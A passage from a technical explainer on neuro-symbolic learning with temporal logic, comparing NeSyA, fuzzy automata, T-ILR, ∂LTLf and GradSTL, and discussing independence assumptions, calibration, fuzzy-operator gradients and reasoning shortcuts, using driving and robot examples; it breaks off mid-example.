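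The images are real, but the conditions were favourable. CAVIAR's human labels for meetings and movements sometimes differ from the automaton's output on when an event starts or ends. Manginas and colleagues therefore ran the automaton on the human labels for the simple activities and used its output as the correct labels, which guarantees that these labels follow exactly the same rule as the system. Training also used a label for every frame, which gives far more information than one label per sequence.

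There were only eight training sequences and three test sequences, averaging 411 frames each. The two baselines used a similar image network followed by an LSTM or a transformer, and had to learn the temporal pattern from the data. The metric is the F1 score, which accounts for both missed events and false detections, averaged over the three labels. Each system ran with ten random seeds at each of three learning rates. At its best learning rate, NeSyA scored 0.85 on the test sequences, the transformer 0.78 and the LSTM 0.56.

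The gap of 0.07 between NeSyA and the transformer is smaller than its standard error, given their standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.14 respectively. All the runs also share the same three test videos, which makes the gap even less certain. Manginas and colleagues advise taking these results "with a grain of salt", but point out that the transformer needed 2.66 million parameters to come this close, about ten times as many as NeSyA. NeSyA's advantage over the LSTM is larger and more believable, and it fits the general expectation that a known rule helps most when data are scarce.

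### What the 0.742 takes for granted

The theorem about traces is exact, but it relies on multiplying the probabilities of all symbols in all frames. This product is correct only if the symbols are independent given the images, both within a frame and between frames, and each output is the correct probability of its symbol.

In the two-image example, the probability that the driver kept the rule is 0.742 if the symbols are independent. If we know only that the outputs are correct for each symbol separately, and not how the symbols depend on each other, it could be anything from 0.70 to 0.90. A violation requires a reason for caution in the first image and a fast car in the second, so its probability is at most 0.3, the probability of a fast car. It is lowest if the road is blocked only when the driver is also tired, which reduces the probability of a reason for caution to 0.8, and if the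 car is fast whenever there is no such reason. The car is then fast without a reason for caution with probability 0.2, which leaves a probability of 0.1 for a violation.

The range can become very wide over longer sequences. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the detector either recognises a particular obstacle in every frame or misses it in every frame, that probability is one in ten.

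Assuming independence can also make NeSyA overestimate a danger. Suppose the network gives "blocked" a probability of 0.1 in each of ten frames because it cannot distinguish an obstacle from a shadow. The same dark patch appears in all ten frames, so the probability that the road was ever blocked is still 0.1. NeSyA would calculate it as 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, and would report a 65% chance of a violation if the car was fast in all ten frames and the one after. For a rule that is broken only if the obstacle is present in all ten frames, NeSyA would instead underestimate the danger, reporting one in ten billion instead of one in ten. No simple safety margin would therefore correct for dependence under every formula.

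Engineers face the same problem when they argue that a car is safe. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) estimated how often a car would hit a stopped vehicle because its laser-based detector missed it. At 40 km/h and ten frames a second, they found that a crash required at least 14 missed frames, nine for the tracking software to lose the vehicle and five more without braking. In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames, which they raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. Assuming the misses were independent, they calculated that the probability of 14 or more in an approach of up to 55 frames was at most 0.0000115.

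They also acknowledge that independence is a reasonable assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones. If the detector misses an unusual car once, it will probably keep missing it. For example, a car whose surface reflects the laser badly will do so in every frame. If one stopped car in a thousand were of this kind, and the detector never detected such cars, they alone would raise the probability to nearly a hundred times the calculated bound.

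The length of a failure also matters because a car can recover from a short one. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, replaced the perception of a simulated car with an error model that switched at random between seeing the vehicle ahead and not seeing it. They made the average detection rate and the typical length of a gap in detection separately adjustable, because they suspected that losing an object for a long interval may matter more than the average error. If so, one detector can be safer than another with the same accuracy per frame.

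### When is an output of 0.8 a probability?

A network is calibrated if its outputs match frequencies. For example, among all images to which it assigns 0.8 for "tired", the driver should be tired in 80%. NeSyA's theorem holds for any numbers between 0 and 1, so it does not show that the network's outputs are calibrated. Training on sequence labels does not guarantee calibration either, because the training loss measures only the verdict on the whole sequence, not the individual symbols.

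A common remedy is temperature scaling, which makes all outputs more or less confident without changing their ranking. Lorello and colleagues include it as an option in their pipeline and learn the scale along with the image classifier. Temperature scaling can help when a network is generally overconfident, but it cannot represent dependence between frames because each output remains a separate number.

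It also cannot recover an object that the detector never reported. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) found that a laser-based detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car in 15.25% of test frames from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. They then tested whether the highest confidence score in a frame could warn of a miss, and it scored 0.436 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Confidence was slightly misleading, probably because frames with a missed object tended to contain more objects, and one of the others would get a high score. If a symbol such as "blocked" depended on this detector, the automaton could receive a value near 0 at the moment of danger, with no sign of the error.

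Yatbaz and colleagues observe that such failures often develop gradually, for example as one vehicle moves behind another. A monitor that used the detector's internal activity over four frames scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for one that used a single frame. This small gain is some evidence that neighbouring frames carry information about each other's errors.

### The dispute over independent symbols

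Most probabilistic neuro-symbolic systems assume that the symbols predicted from a single input are independent, and researchers disagree about how much harm this does. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) began the criticism with the example of a traffic light whose red and green lights must never be on together. A network with one output per light computes the probability that both are on as the product of the two outputs, so it can satisfy the rule with certainty only if one output is 0. It therefore cannot represent a 50% chance that only red is on and a 50% chance that only green is on, though the rule permits this.

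Their general theorem covers every logical constraint. An independent model satisfies a constraint with certainty only if it sets the probabilities of some symbols to 0 or 1, and those symbols' values alone make the constraint true. Training towards the constraint therefore favours confident answers even where the data don't justify them. The best solutions are also often disconnected, so training can settle on one and have no gradual path to a better one.

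Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attributed the bias towards arbitrary certainty to the loss rather than to the independence assumption. The criticised version of the loss trains only on examples that satisfy the rule, whereas the loss as originally derived also includes examples that break it. They built the traffic light from handwritten digits, trained on both kinds of example, and saw no such bias. Their reply is relevant to NeSyA, which also trains on both kinds.

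The critics answered that the digit experiment was too easy, because only one way of reading the images was consistent with its labels. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues used pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1, with a label for whether the two digits differ. Swapping all zeros and ones leaves every label correct. All 20 training runs learned to tell whether the digits differed, but 11 confidently read zeros as ones and ones as zeros.

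For a pair of different digits, a model that represented the ambiguity would give probability 0.5 to "0, 1" and 0.5 to "1, 0". An independent model cannot do this. If each digit has probability 0.5 of being a 1, all four combinations get 0.25, including the two in which the digits are equal, so the probability that the digits differ is only 0.5. An independent model can bring that probability close to 1 only by putting nearly all the probability on one of the two correct combinations. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that independent models can represent this kind of uncertainty only in extremely rare cases.

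Negative examples remove the bias in the traffic-light problem, but they do not help where the labels are ambiguous. Assuming that symbols are independent also does no harm in principle when an image fully determines them, because the correct probabilities are then all 0 or 1. Van Krieken and colleagues give a self-driving car with a partly blocked view as a case where the image does not fully determine the symbols. This is a problem for safety rules, because a reliable probability matters most when the car cannot see properly.

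One remedy is to have the network model the symbols jointly. The model in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) starts with all symbols hidden and fills them in over several steps, each time taking into account those already filled in. Symbols are independent within a step, but the sequence of steps creates dependence between them. The model was tested on BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images in which a system must work out which actions are open to a car. The average gap between confidence in a symbol and its accuracy was 38.9 percentage points for DeepProbLog, which assumed independence in this test, and 18.9 for the diffusion model. BEARS, an ensemble of several independent models, did slightly better at 16.0, but that is still a large gap for a probability that a safety rule would rely on. The three systems were almost equally good at predicting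 the permitted actions, so a test of the final answers alone would not have shown the difference in calibration.

In exchange, the diffusion model's answers are approximate, because it draws many samples of the symbols, applies the rule to each and takes the most frequent result. Its training also scales well only if the rule has a compact circuit or the answer divides into separate parts. A single verdict of "kept" or "broken" does not divide, but a compiled automaton would be a natural candidate for the circuit. All the experiments used single inputs rather than video.

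### Letting one frame depend on the last

NeSyA's automaton keeps track of earlier frames, but the probability of each symbol depends only on the current image. The probability of "blocked" therefore doesn't take the previous frame into account, although a road that was blocked a tenth of a second ago is almost certainly still blocked.

De Smet, Venturato and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models*, add this missing connection. In their models, the probability of the symbols at each step depends on the symbols at the previous step as well as on the new data:

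P(S₀, …, Sₙ) = P(S₀ | N₀) × ∏ P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Nₜ₊₁),

where Sₜ stands for the symbols at step t and Nₜ for the data that the network processes. Logical rules, fixed probabilities or another neural network can define the transition from one step to the next. The word "relational" means that the rules can refer to objects, such as "any monster near the player", so the same rule applies however many monsters there are.

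A model of this kind could better describe the detector from the earlier example. Suppose the detector misses an obstacle in 10% of frames overall, but a miss is followed by another miss 95% of the time. The probability of ten misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.95⁹, or about 6%, far closer to the fully correlated case than to the independent one. But the designer must decide to include a hidden symbol for "the detector is missing this object" and must supply the 95% figure. If real failures last longer than the model predicts, its probabilities will again be too optimistic.

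Calculation also becomes harder, because a model with dependent symbols must track their combinations as well as the automaton's state, while NeSyA tracks only the state. Five symbols have 32 combinations, so a full table of transitions between them has about a thousand entries. For twenty symbols, the table has about a trillion. De Smet and colleagues reduce the work by dividing the symbols into groups that are independent given the observations, and by using a particle filter. The filter keeps a sample of possible current situations and, for each one, computes the discrete part of the next step exactly. The program also uses samples to estimate the derivatives for training.

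Sampling makes long sequences feasible. In an experiment with images from the video game NetHack, one training update on a batch took about a quarter of a second, whereas an earlier neuro-symbolic system, VAEL, failed to process a single sequence of ten images within six hours, even on a smaller grid. However, sampling only estimates the probability, and it is least reliable for rare events, which violations should be in a safety application. If a dangerous situation has a probability of one in 100,000, a thousand samples will usually not include it.

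In the image experiment, the models generated game sequences that followed a given list of moves. On a 10 × 10 grid, the player ended up in the right place in 89.6% of cases, compared with 30.6% for a transformer. De Smet and colleagues could also add a new constraint after training, such as a forbidden area, and the generated player stayed out of it. The guarantee covers what the model generates, but not whether a network has correctly recognised a forbidden area in a photograph.

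The second experiment is closer to judging a safety rule, since the task was to predict whether an enemy would kill the player at some point in a sequence. The models received exact starting coordinates and moves instead of images, and had to learn how the enemies behave. Under the training conditions of one enemy and ten steps, the transformer was more accurate, at 75.7% against 64.5% for the Markov model (averaged over the two outcomes). With two enemies, twenty steps and a larger grid, the Markov model reached 77.1% and the transformer fell to 41.5%. The known rules of the game evidently helped the Markov model cope with unfamiliar situations. But because the input was already symbolic, the experiment did not test whether the model can correct for perception errors that persist from frame to frame.

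## Scoring the formula directly, without an automaton

NeSyA and the fuzzy automaton both need an automaton for the rule before training, and its size can be doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Both methods must also update the automaton's states one image at a time. In 2025 Andreoni and colleagues introduced T-ILR (temporal iterative local refinement), which evaluates the formula directly on the network's outputs, without an automaton. It works from the symbols up to the full condition, like the first table for the driving rule, but with degrees of truth instead of yes and no. Its successor from August 2026, ∂LTLf, has a simpler design and offers a choice of three sets of fuzzy operators.

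Both systems follow the formula's syntax tree. For G(a → F b), which requires every a to have a b at the same step or later, the tree has G at the top, the implication below it, a and F b below the implication, and b below F. The network supplies values of a and b for every image. Each operator computes a row of values, one per step, from the rows beneath it, and the first value in G's row is the score for the whole sequence. Joining a second rule to the first with "and" only adds the second rule's nodes to the tree, whereas an automaton for both rules may need a state for every pair of states from the two separate automata.

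### Three ways to calculate "and" and "or"

In all three sets of operators, ¬a is 1 − a, and a → b means ¬a ∨ b. The sets differ in how they calculate "and" and "or":

| Operators | a ∧ b | a ∨ b |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller of a and b | the larger of a and b |
| Product | a × b | a + b − a × b |
| Łukasiewicz | a + b − 1, but at least 0 | a + b, but at most 1 |

T-ILR uses the Gödel operators, and the fuzzy automaton uses the Product operators. All three sets of operators give the ordinary truth values when every input is 0 or 1.

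G is an "and" over the present step and all later ones, and F is an "or" over the same steps. X takes the value from the next step, or 0 if there is none, while N takes 1 if there is none. For "until", Andreoni and colleagues work backwards from the end of the sequence:

v(φ U ψ, i) = v(ψ, i) ∨ [v(φ, i) ∧ v(φ U ψ, i + 1)],

where v(φ, i) is the value of φ at step i, and the value of the "until" beyond the last step is 0. Either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the whole "until" formula holds from the next step on.

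Suppose the factory rule ¬package U inspected is scored on two images, where ¬package has the values 0.5 and 0.4 and "inspected" has the values 0.6 and 0.7. The second step is the last, so the formula has the same value as "inspected", 0.7. At the first step, the Product operators give 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for the conjunction of ¬package now and the formula at the next step, and 0.6 + 0.35 − 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.74 for the whole formula.

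### One formula, four scores

Andreoni and colleagues illustrate their method with G(a → F b) on three images, using the Gödel operators. The table extends their example to the other two sets of operators.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score of G(a → F b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
| b | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | |
| Gödel: F b | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | |
| Gödel: a → F b | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
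| Product: F b | 0.811 | 0.79 | 0.7 | |
| Product: a → F b | 0.849 | 0.979 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Łukasiewicz: F b | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | |
| Łukasiewicz: a → F b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

None of these scores is the probability that the sequence keeps the rule. If the network's outputs are correct probabilities and all the symbols are independent, we can calculate that probability from the position of the last b, because the rule holds exactly when no a comes after it:

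- b occurs at step 3: 0.7
- the last b is at step 2, with no a at step 3: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072
- the last b is at step 1, with no a at steps 2 and 3: 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.015
- neither a nor b ever occurs: 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.027

The total is 0.814, and the Product score comes closest. Its three values for a → F b in the table are exact probabilities, but multiplying them treats the three implications as independent. If b holds at step 3, all three are true, so the probability that they all hold is higher than the product, 0.78.

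Each set of operators is exact for one kind of relationship between events. The Gödel "or" is exact when one event never occurs without the other, the Product "or" when the events are independent, and the Łukasiewicz "or" when they never occur together. A formula such as G(a → F b) combines events that are related in different ways, so no single set of operators is exact for all of them.

The direction of the errors also varies. If the outputs are correct for each symbol but the symbols may depend on each other in any way, the probability of satisfying G(a → F b) in the example could be anything from 0.7 to 1. Gödel gives the lowest possible value and Łukasiewicz the highest. The order is reversed for the rule "the car is never fast" with a value of 0.9 for ¬fast in each of ten images. The probability could then be anything from 0 to 0.9, and Gödel gives 0.9 while Łukasiewicz gives 0. If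 the symbols are independent, the probability is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so an operator who read the Gödel score as a 90% chance of safety would overlook about a 65% chance of a violation.

For some formulas, including the driving rule, the Product score equals the exact probability under independence. In the two-image example from the earlier sections, "tired ∨ blocked" has the value 0.86 at the first step and ¬fast has the value 0.7 at the second, so the implication at the first step has the value 1 − 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.742. At the last step, N ¬fast is automatically 1, so the score is 0.742. This matches NeSyA's score, whereas the fuzzy automaton gave 0.648 with the same Product operators. The formula uses each symbol of each image only once, so every multiplication combines independent events. Translating the rule into an automaton introduced the overlapping routes that the fuzzy "or" handled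 wrongly.

### Two ways of writing the same factory rule

Logicians often define one temporal operator in terms of others, and engineers rely on these equivalences when they rewrite a specification. Weak "until", written W, does not require the second event to happen. In ordinary LTLf, φ W ψ means the same as (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ. Andreoni and colleagues show that this equivalence fails for the Product and Łukasiewicz operators. Their counterexample uses the same numbers as the factory example above.

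The direct calculation of W uses the recursion for "until", but with the value 1 beyond the last step. With Product operators, the value at the second step is 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.28 = 0.82, and the value at the first is 0.6 + 0.41 − 0.246 = 0.764. The other way of writing the rule joins "until", at 0.74, and "never package", at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, with an "or", which gives 0.74 + 0.2 − 0.148 = 0.792. Both parts of this second version use the absence of packaging at step 1, but the Product "or" treats them as independent. The gap is wider with Łukasiewicz operators, where the direct calculation gives 1 and the second version gives 0.8. Gödel operators give 0.6 both ways.

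Some equivalences hold in all three sets, including F φ = true U φ and G φ = ¬F¬φ. Only Gödel preserves all the equivalences between temporal operators that Andreoni and colleagues examine. Its "and" and "or" distribute over each other, so repeating part of a formula does not change the result. But Gödel does not preserve every law of classical logic. For example, "the road is blocked or it is not" gets only 0.5 when "blocked" has the value 0.5.

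∂LTLf therefore gives W its own recursive definition under the Product and Łukasiewicz operators, but the score still depends on how a designer writes the rule.

### What the refinement layer contributed

Andreoni and colleagues chose Gödel operators for T-ILR partly because these operators preserve the equivalences. They also adapted its refinement layer from an earlier method for rules without time. The layer starts from a formula that links the rule φ to a label y, (φ → y) ∧ (¬φ → ¬y), with y initially set to 0. It searches for the smallest change to the network's outputs and to y that makes this formula fully true. Finding that change is intractable in general but easy for a single connective, so the layer computes values up the formula's tree and then passes adjustments back down, one connective at a time. The loss compares the adjusted y with the true label.

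On the 20 DECLARE formulas, T-ILR reached an average accuracy of 87.94% with one digit per image, about four percentage points above the original fuzzy automaton. It was better on nine formulas and worse on six. With the multi-label data, it reached 83.70%, about seven points above the automaton, and was better on 13 formulas and worse on seven. A second test used sequences of up to 20 images and rules with two to four symbols. On the longest sequences, with four symbols and one symbol per image, T-ILR took 4.3 minutes to train and recognised 60.47% of the images. On average, the fuzzy automaton took 44.6 minutes and recognised 25.31%. Its training reached the one-hour time limit on two of the five formulas.

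T-ILR was faster, but 60% accuracy is poor for handwritten digits. Andreoni and colleagues thought that one yes-or-no label per sequence becomes too little information as the number of possible sequences grows. Their 2026 results suggest another cause, because ∂LTLf with Product operators, trained with the same kind of label, recognised more than 97% of images from four classes.

Those results also suggest that T-ILR's refinement layer added computation time without improving what the network learned. ∂LTLf has no such layer and compares the formula's score with the label through binary cross-entropy. With Gödel operators, its average accuracies matched T-ILR's to one decimal place in every configuration. On the longest sequences with four classes, its temporal calculation took 0.027 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 9.25 seconds for T-ILR.

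### Why Gödel operators train poorly

The network learns only from outputs that affect the score. The table shows the derivative of the score of G(a → F b) with respect to each output in the three-image example, where a₁ is the value of a for the first image.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
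| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With Gödel operators, the score equals b₃. If the label is "broken", training lowers b₃, which is correct because the rule cannot be broken when b occurs at the last step. But the other five outputs receive no correction. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) calls such operators single-passing and proves that any combination of single-passing functions is also single-passing. A longer formula or sequence therefore does not help. With 600 images, at most one output of one image receives a correction.

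The selected output can also change abruptly after a small adjustment. Van Krieken and colleagues consider the formula (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ c), starting from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The left bracket has the lower value, so training raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the right bracket has the lower value, so training lowers a. It never raises b or c, although raising both would make the formula true. Training solved this formula in 88.8% of attempts from random starting points. It can get stuck in many more ways when a rule has several parts and involves many images.

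Łukasiewicz operators fail differently. In the example, the sums in all three implications exceed 1, so the operators cap them at 1 and small changes in the network's outputs don't affect the score. If the label is "broken", a score of 1 is as wrong as possible, yet the network receives no correction. "Always" has the opposite problem, because its value stays at 0 until the average over all n steps exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten steps and 0.995 for 200. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that only 1/n! of all possible inputs meet this condition, or about one in 3.6 million for ten steps. An untrained network will rarely meet it, because its outputs are mostly intermediate values.

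Product operators send some correction to all six outputs in the example. However, *sLTN* (2026), a paper on a newer version of Logic Tensor Networks, describes how their derivatives can become very small in long chains of "and". The derivative for one step is the product of the values at all the other steps. If ten steps each have the value 0.5, this derivative is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002.

Cross-entropy largely removes this problem for sequences labelled "kept". The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the derivative for a step with value x becomes 1/x and no longer depends on the other steps. Van Krieken and colleagues recommend this logarithmic form for "always", partly because multiplying many small numbers can give a result too small for a computer to represent. But 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0, so *sLTN* advises stabilising the calculation near 0.

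### Up to eight classes of images

For their 2026 experiments, Andreoni and colleagues adapted the benchmark of Lorello and colleagues to make it harder. They removed the labels for single images and automaton states, leaving only the label for each whole sequence. They also removed conditions that compare images, to test temporal reasoning alone. At each step, the network receives one image from each of three parallel streams. The images show either handwritten digits from MNIST or clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

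A rule consists of one to four DECLARE patterns joined by "and", and each pattern adds two classes of images. Each experiment used 1,000 sequences of two to ten steps, 800 of them for training, and was run ten times from different starting points. The table gives averages over two groups of patterns and both image collections.

| Classes | Product: grounding / sequence | Gödel: grounding / sequence | Łukasiewicz: grounding / sequence |
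|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% / 99.9% | 99.9% / 99.9% | 94.9% / 96.6% |
| 4 | 97.7% / 98.9% | 62.2% / 90.0% | 64.0% / 90.6% |
| 6 | 93.3% / 97.0% | 32.1% / 88.6% | 49.2% / 89.3% |
| 8 | 89.2% / 96.0% | 19.9% / 86.2% | 37.6% / 87.7% |

With eight classes, guessing would give a grounding accuracy of 12.5%, so the Gödel version learned very little about the images. Its sequence accuracy was 86.2%, but a purely neural comparison system scored between 82% and 89% with eight classes while recognising fewer than one image in five. The labels were probably so unbalanced that a system could score well by giving the same answer almost every time. In a separate experiment on long sequences, Andreoni and colleagues chose rules that kept the labels more balanced, and the Gödel version's sequence accuracy with eight classes fell to between 50% and 57%.

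The results fit the gradient analysis. All the versions use the same image network, data and loss, and differ only in their operators. With four classes, some Gödel and Łukasiewicz runs still did very well while many others got stuck at low accuracy, as one would expect if success depends on which outputs happen to receive the first corrections.

### A fairer race between three systems

The long-sequence experiment compared the Product version of ∂LTLf with NeSyA and the modified fuzzy automaton, which rescales its state values and uses cross-entropy. The sequences of MNIST images ranged from 20 to 200 steps. The table shows averages over ten runs at length 200. The time covers only the temporal calculation, per pass through the training data.

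| Classes | System | Grounding accuracy | Sequence accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | ∂LTLf | 97.7% | 97.6% | 0.008 s |
| 4 | Modified fuzzy automaton | 97.8% | 97.5% | 3.69 s |
| 4 | NeSyA | 97.8% | 97.6% | 5.89 s |
| 8 | ∂LTLf | 95.6% | 94.7% | 1.57 s |
| 8 | Modified fuzzy automaton | 92.2% | 86.3% | 23.84 s |
| 8 | NeSyA | 95.0% | 92.9% | 32.58 s |

With four classes, the modified fuzzy automaton was at most 0.2 percentage points behind NeSyA at every length on both measures. Manginas and colleagues found a much larger gap with the original version. That version failed here too, recognising 22.8% of images from four classes at length 200. Most of the earlier gap therefore seems to come from the old loss and the shrinking totals, rather than from a general disadvantage of fuzzy semantics for training.

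The comparison does not fully separate the causes. Rescaling the states and summing the accepting ones also makes the fuzzy automaton behave more like a probabilistic one, so the modification partly changes the semantics. The modified version still falls behind NeSyA on long sequences with eight classes. Errors in its fuzzy calculation may matter more when the automaton is large, but the experiment does not test this.

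NeSyA's results are more surprising because it calculates exact probabilities, and the benchmark draws every image independently, which suits its assumption that frames are independent. Yet it did no better than the approximate Product score, and with eight classes ∂LTLf was slightly ahead of both automata from length 60 onwards. With MNIST digits, short sequences and six classes, NeSyA's average grounding accuracy in one group of patterns was 91.3%, compared with 95.7% for ∂LTLf. This difference was not statistically significant, and one or two failed runs out of ten may explain it. Andreoni and colleagues do not settle what causes the remaining differences, but they suggest giving all three systems the same network outputs and comparing the resulting gradients.

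Exact probabilities could still be valuable when someone has to act on the score. The benchmark only checks whether a score is above or below 0.5. A system that gives 0.51 to every sequence that satisfies the rule and 0.49 to every other sequence would get full marks, but its scores would be useless as estimates of risk.

### Where the time savings come from

∂LTLf was between 15 and about 740 times faster than the automata at length 200. The speedup depends on the operators in the rule. The four-class rule used two "response" patterns, which need only G and F. A graphics processor can calculate these for all steps together, so the time hardly changed between length 20 and length 200. The eight-class rule used "precedence" patterns, which contain "until". The recursion for "until" must process the steps one by one, and the time rose from 0.16 to 1.57 seconds, roughly in proportion to length.

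These times exclude the image network, which takes equally long in all three systems, so the total training times differ by smaller ratios. They also exclude the time spent building automata, which ∂LTLf does not need.

The automata have an advantage for a monitor in a moving car. They read images in order and only need to update their states when a new one arrives. ∂LTLf works backwards from the last image, so in its present form it has to recalculate the score from the new end of the sequence each time. The benchmark does not measure this difference because its task is to judge finished recordings, where working backwards is not a problem.

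### How far the benchmark reaches

Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They used artificial sequences because they know of no sufficiently large collection of real sequences with labels for temporal rules. The rules are simple combinations of DECLARE patterns, without deeply nested temporal operators. They trained all the systems with the same settings, taken from a related benchmark, and did not search thoroughly for the best settings for each one.

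The rules chosen for the long sequences may favour Product operators. In a "response" pattern, the verdict depends on what happens from the last b onwards, and in a "precedence" pattern it depends on which of two events comes first, so most images in a random sequence of 200 steps have no influence on the verdict. This choice kept the labels balanced, since random sequences of that length would almost always break a rule that any step can violate. But many safety rules can be violated at any step. If an untrained network gave every symbol the value 0.5, the Product score of the driving rule over 200 steps would be about 10⁻⁴¹, where standard 32-bit arithmetic starts to lose precision. The experiments do not show how well ∂LTLf would train on such a rule at this length.

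The training and test sequences also both draw on the standard training images of each collection. At length 200, the 800 training sequences contain 480,000 images, while MNIST has about 48,000 training images of eight digits, so nearly every image in the test sequences has probably appeared during training, though never with its own label. This affects all the systems equally, so it does not explain their ranking, but it makes the grounding accuracies weaker evidence of how well the systems recognize unfamiliar images.

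### GradSTL and the proof of its scoring code

If software that scores formulas contains a mistake in the derivative, it would train a network towards the wrong goal without any obvious sign. GradSTL addresses this problem for signal temporal logic. Chevallier and colleagues used the theorem prover Isabelle both to prove results about the score and its derivative and to generate the program code. This avoids translating the verified definitions by hand, although the proof still relies on a small trusted layer that turns them into OCaml code.

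GradSTL also evaluates a formula recursively, but its operators have time windows and the measurements may arrive at irregular intervals. At each new sample, it subtracts the time since the previous sample from both ends of the window. A sample counts if the window contains 0. For the earlier requirement that the car slow down within two seconds, the window at the first sample is [0, 2]. At 0.8 seconds it becomes [−0.8, 1.2], and at 1.9 seconds [−1.9, 0.1]. At 3.1 seconds it would be [−3.1, −1.1], which doesn't contain 0, so the calculation stops before that sample. According to Chevallier and colleagues, earlier systems for training with STL either assumed regular sampling or covered only part of the language.

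Ordinary STL robustness uses minimums and maximums, which have the same drawback as the Gödel operators: only one value determines the result. GradSTL replaces the maximum of a and b with

γ ln(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ)),

where γ is a positive number that controls the smoothing, and it treats the minimum similarly. Every input now has some influence, and the function has a derivative everywhere. As γ approaches 0, the result approaches the ordinary maximum.

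The two main theorems require different values of γ. The theorem about derivatives holds when γ is greater than 0, while the theorem that a positive score means a true formula and a negative score a false one holds in the limit as γ approaches 0. With noticeable smoothing, the sign can be wrong. Suppose a rule requires at least one of two conditions, and both fail with a robustness of −1. The ordinary maximum is −1, so the rule is broken. With γ = 2, however, the smoothed value is −1 + 2 ln 2, or about 0.39, which wrongly indicates that the rule holds. A user who trains with smoothing should therefore recheck the final result without it.

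In the case study, a medical robot has 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bed and return to its dock. It must stay at the cabinet and at the bedside for five seconds each, keep below a speed limit and avoid the furniture. The path starts as straight lines that pass through some of the furniture. GradSTL computes a score from 50 points along this path, placed closer together where a collision is more likely, and an optimiser moves the points to improve the score. After 500 rounds, the path meets all the requirements.

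The optimiser changes the coordinates of the path directly. The robot's position and the layout of the room are both known, so no camera has to find the bed. The proof guarantees that the code evaluates the formula correctly for the numbers it receives, but not that those numbers describe the real room. If the robot estimated its position from images and was wrong by half a metre, GradSTL could correctly calculate a positive score for the estimated path while the robot drove into the bed.

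## When a labelled sequence cannot tell two symbols apart

The fuzzy automaton, NeSyA and ∂LTLf score a formula in different ways, but all three learn their symbols from labels on sequences. If two symbols play the same role in the formula, these labels cannot distinguish them, however exact the score. For example, the driving rule treats a tired driver and a blocked road alike, so a network that always mistakes each for the other still classifies every sequence correctly.

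The mistake becomes apparent when a second rule uses the same network. Suppose whenever the driver is tired, the car must sound an alert in the next step: G(tired → N alert). The table shows the four-step trace from the first section alongside the readings of a network that has swapped the two symbols. The car sounds the alert one step after the network reports "tired".

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
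|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver is tired | no | yes | no | yes |
| Road is blocked | no | no | yes | no |
| Network reports "tired" | no | no | yes | no |
| Network reports "blocked" | no | yes | no | yes |
| Network's tired ∨ blocked | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Alert sounds | no | no | no | yes |

The network's values for "tired ∨ blocked" are all correct, so its verdict on the driving rule is correct too. But the driver is tired at step 2, and the car gives no alert at step 3. The alert comes at step 4, in response to the blocked road. A monitor using the same network would report that the car had followed the alert rule.

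*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure with dashcam images. A car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights, and its network learns to report both as red lights. Every decision to stop is still correct. A later rule allows the car to proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians, but the network reports none even when people are crossing.

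### Renamings that preserve every label

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, treat such mistakes as renamings. A renaming α replaces each symbol with one from the same set, and it may send two symbols to the same one. Here α(x) is the trace x after the replacement, and φ(x) is the formula's verdict on x. A renaming that changes at least one symbol is a reasoning shortcut if φ(α(x)) = φ(x) for every training sequence x. It is an unremovable shortcut if the equation holds for every possible trace. More recordings labelled with the formula's verdict can rule out a shortcut unless it is unremovable.

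Two bricklaying rules from the 2023 paper by Umili and colleagues show what to look for. In the pyramid, brick 0 rests on bricks 1 and 2, so both must be in place whenever brick 0 is:

G(b₀ → (b₁ ∧ b₂)).

Swapping b₁ and b₂ leaves the formula unchanged, so training may settle on either the correct assignment of symbols to bricks or the swapped one. On a balanced dataset, the correct assignment gives 100% recognition accuracy, while the swapped one gives 33% because only brick 0 is recognised.

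The gate has two separate columns, with brick 0 on brick 2 and brick 1 on brick 3:

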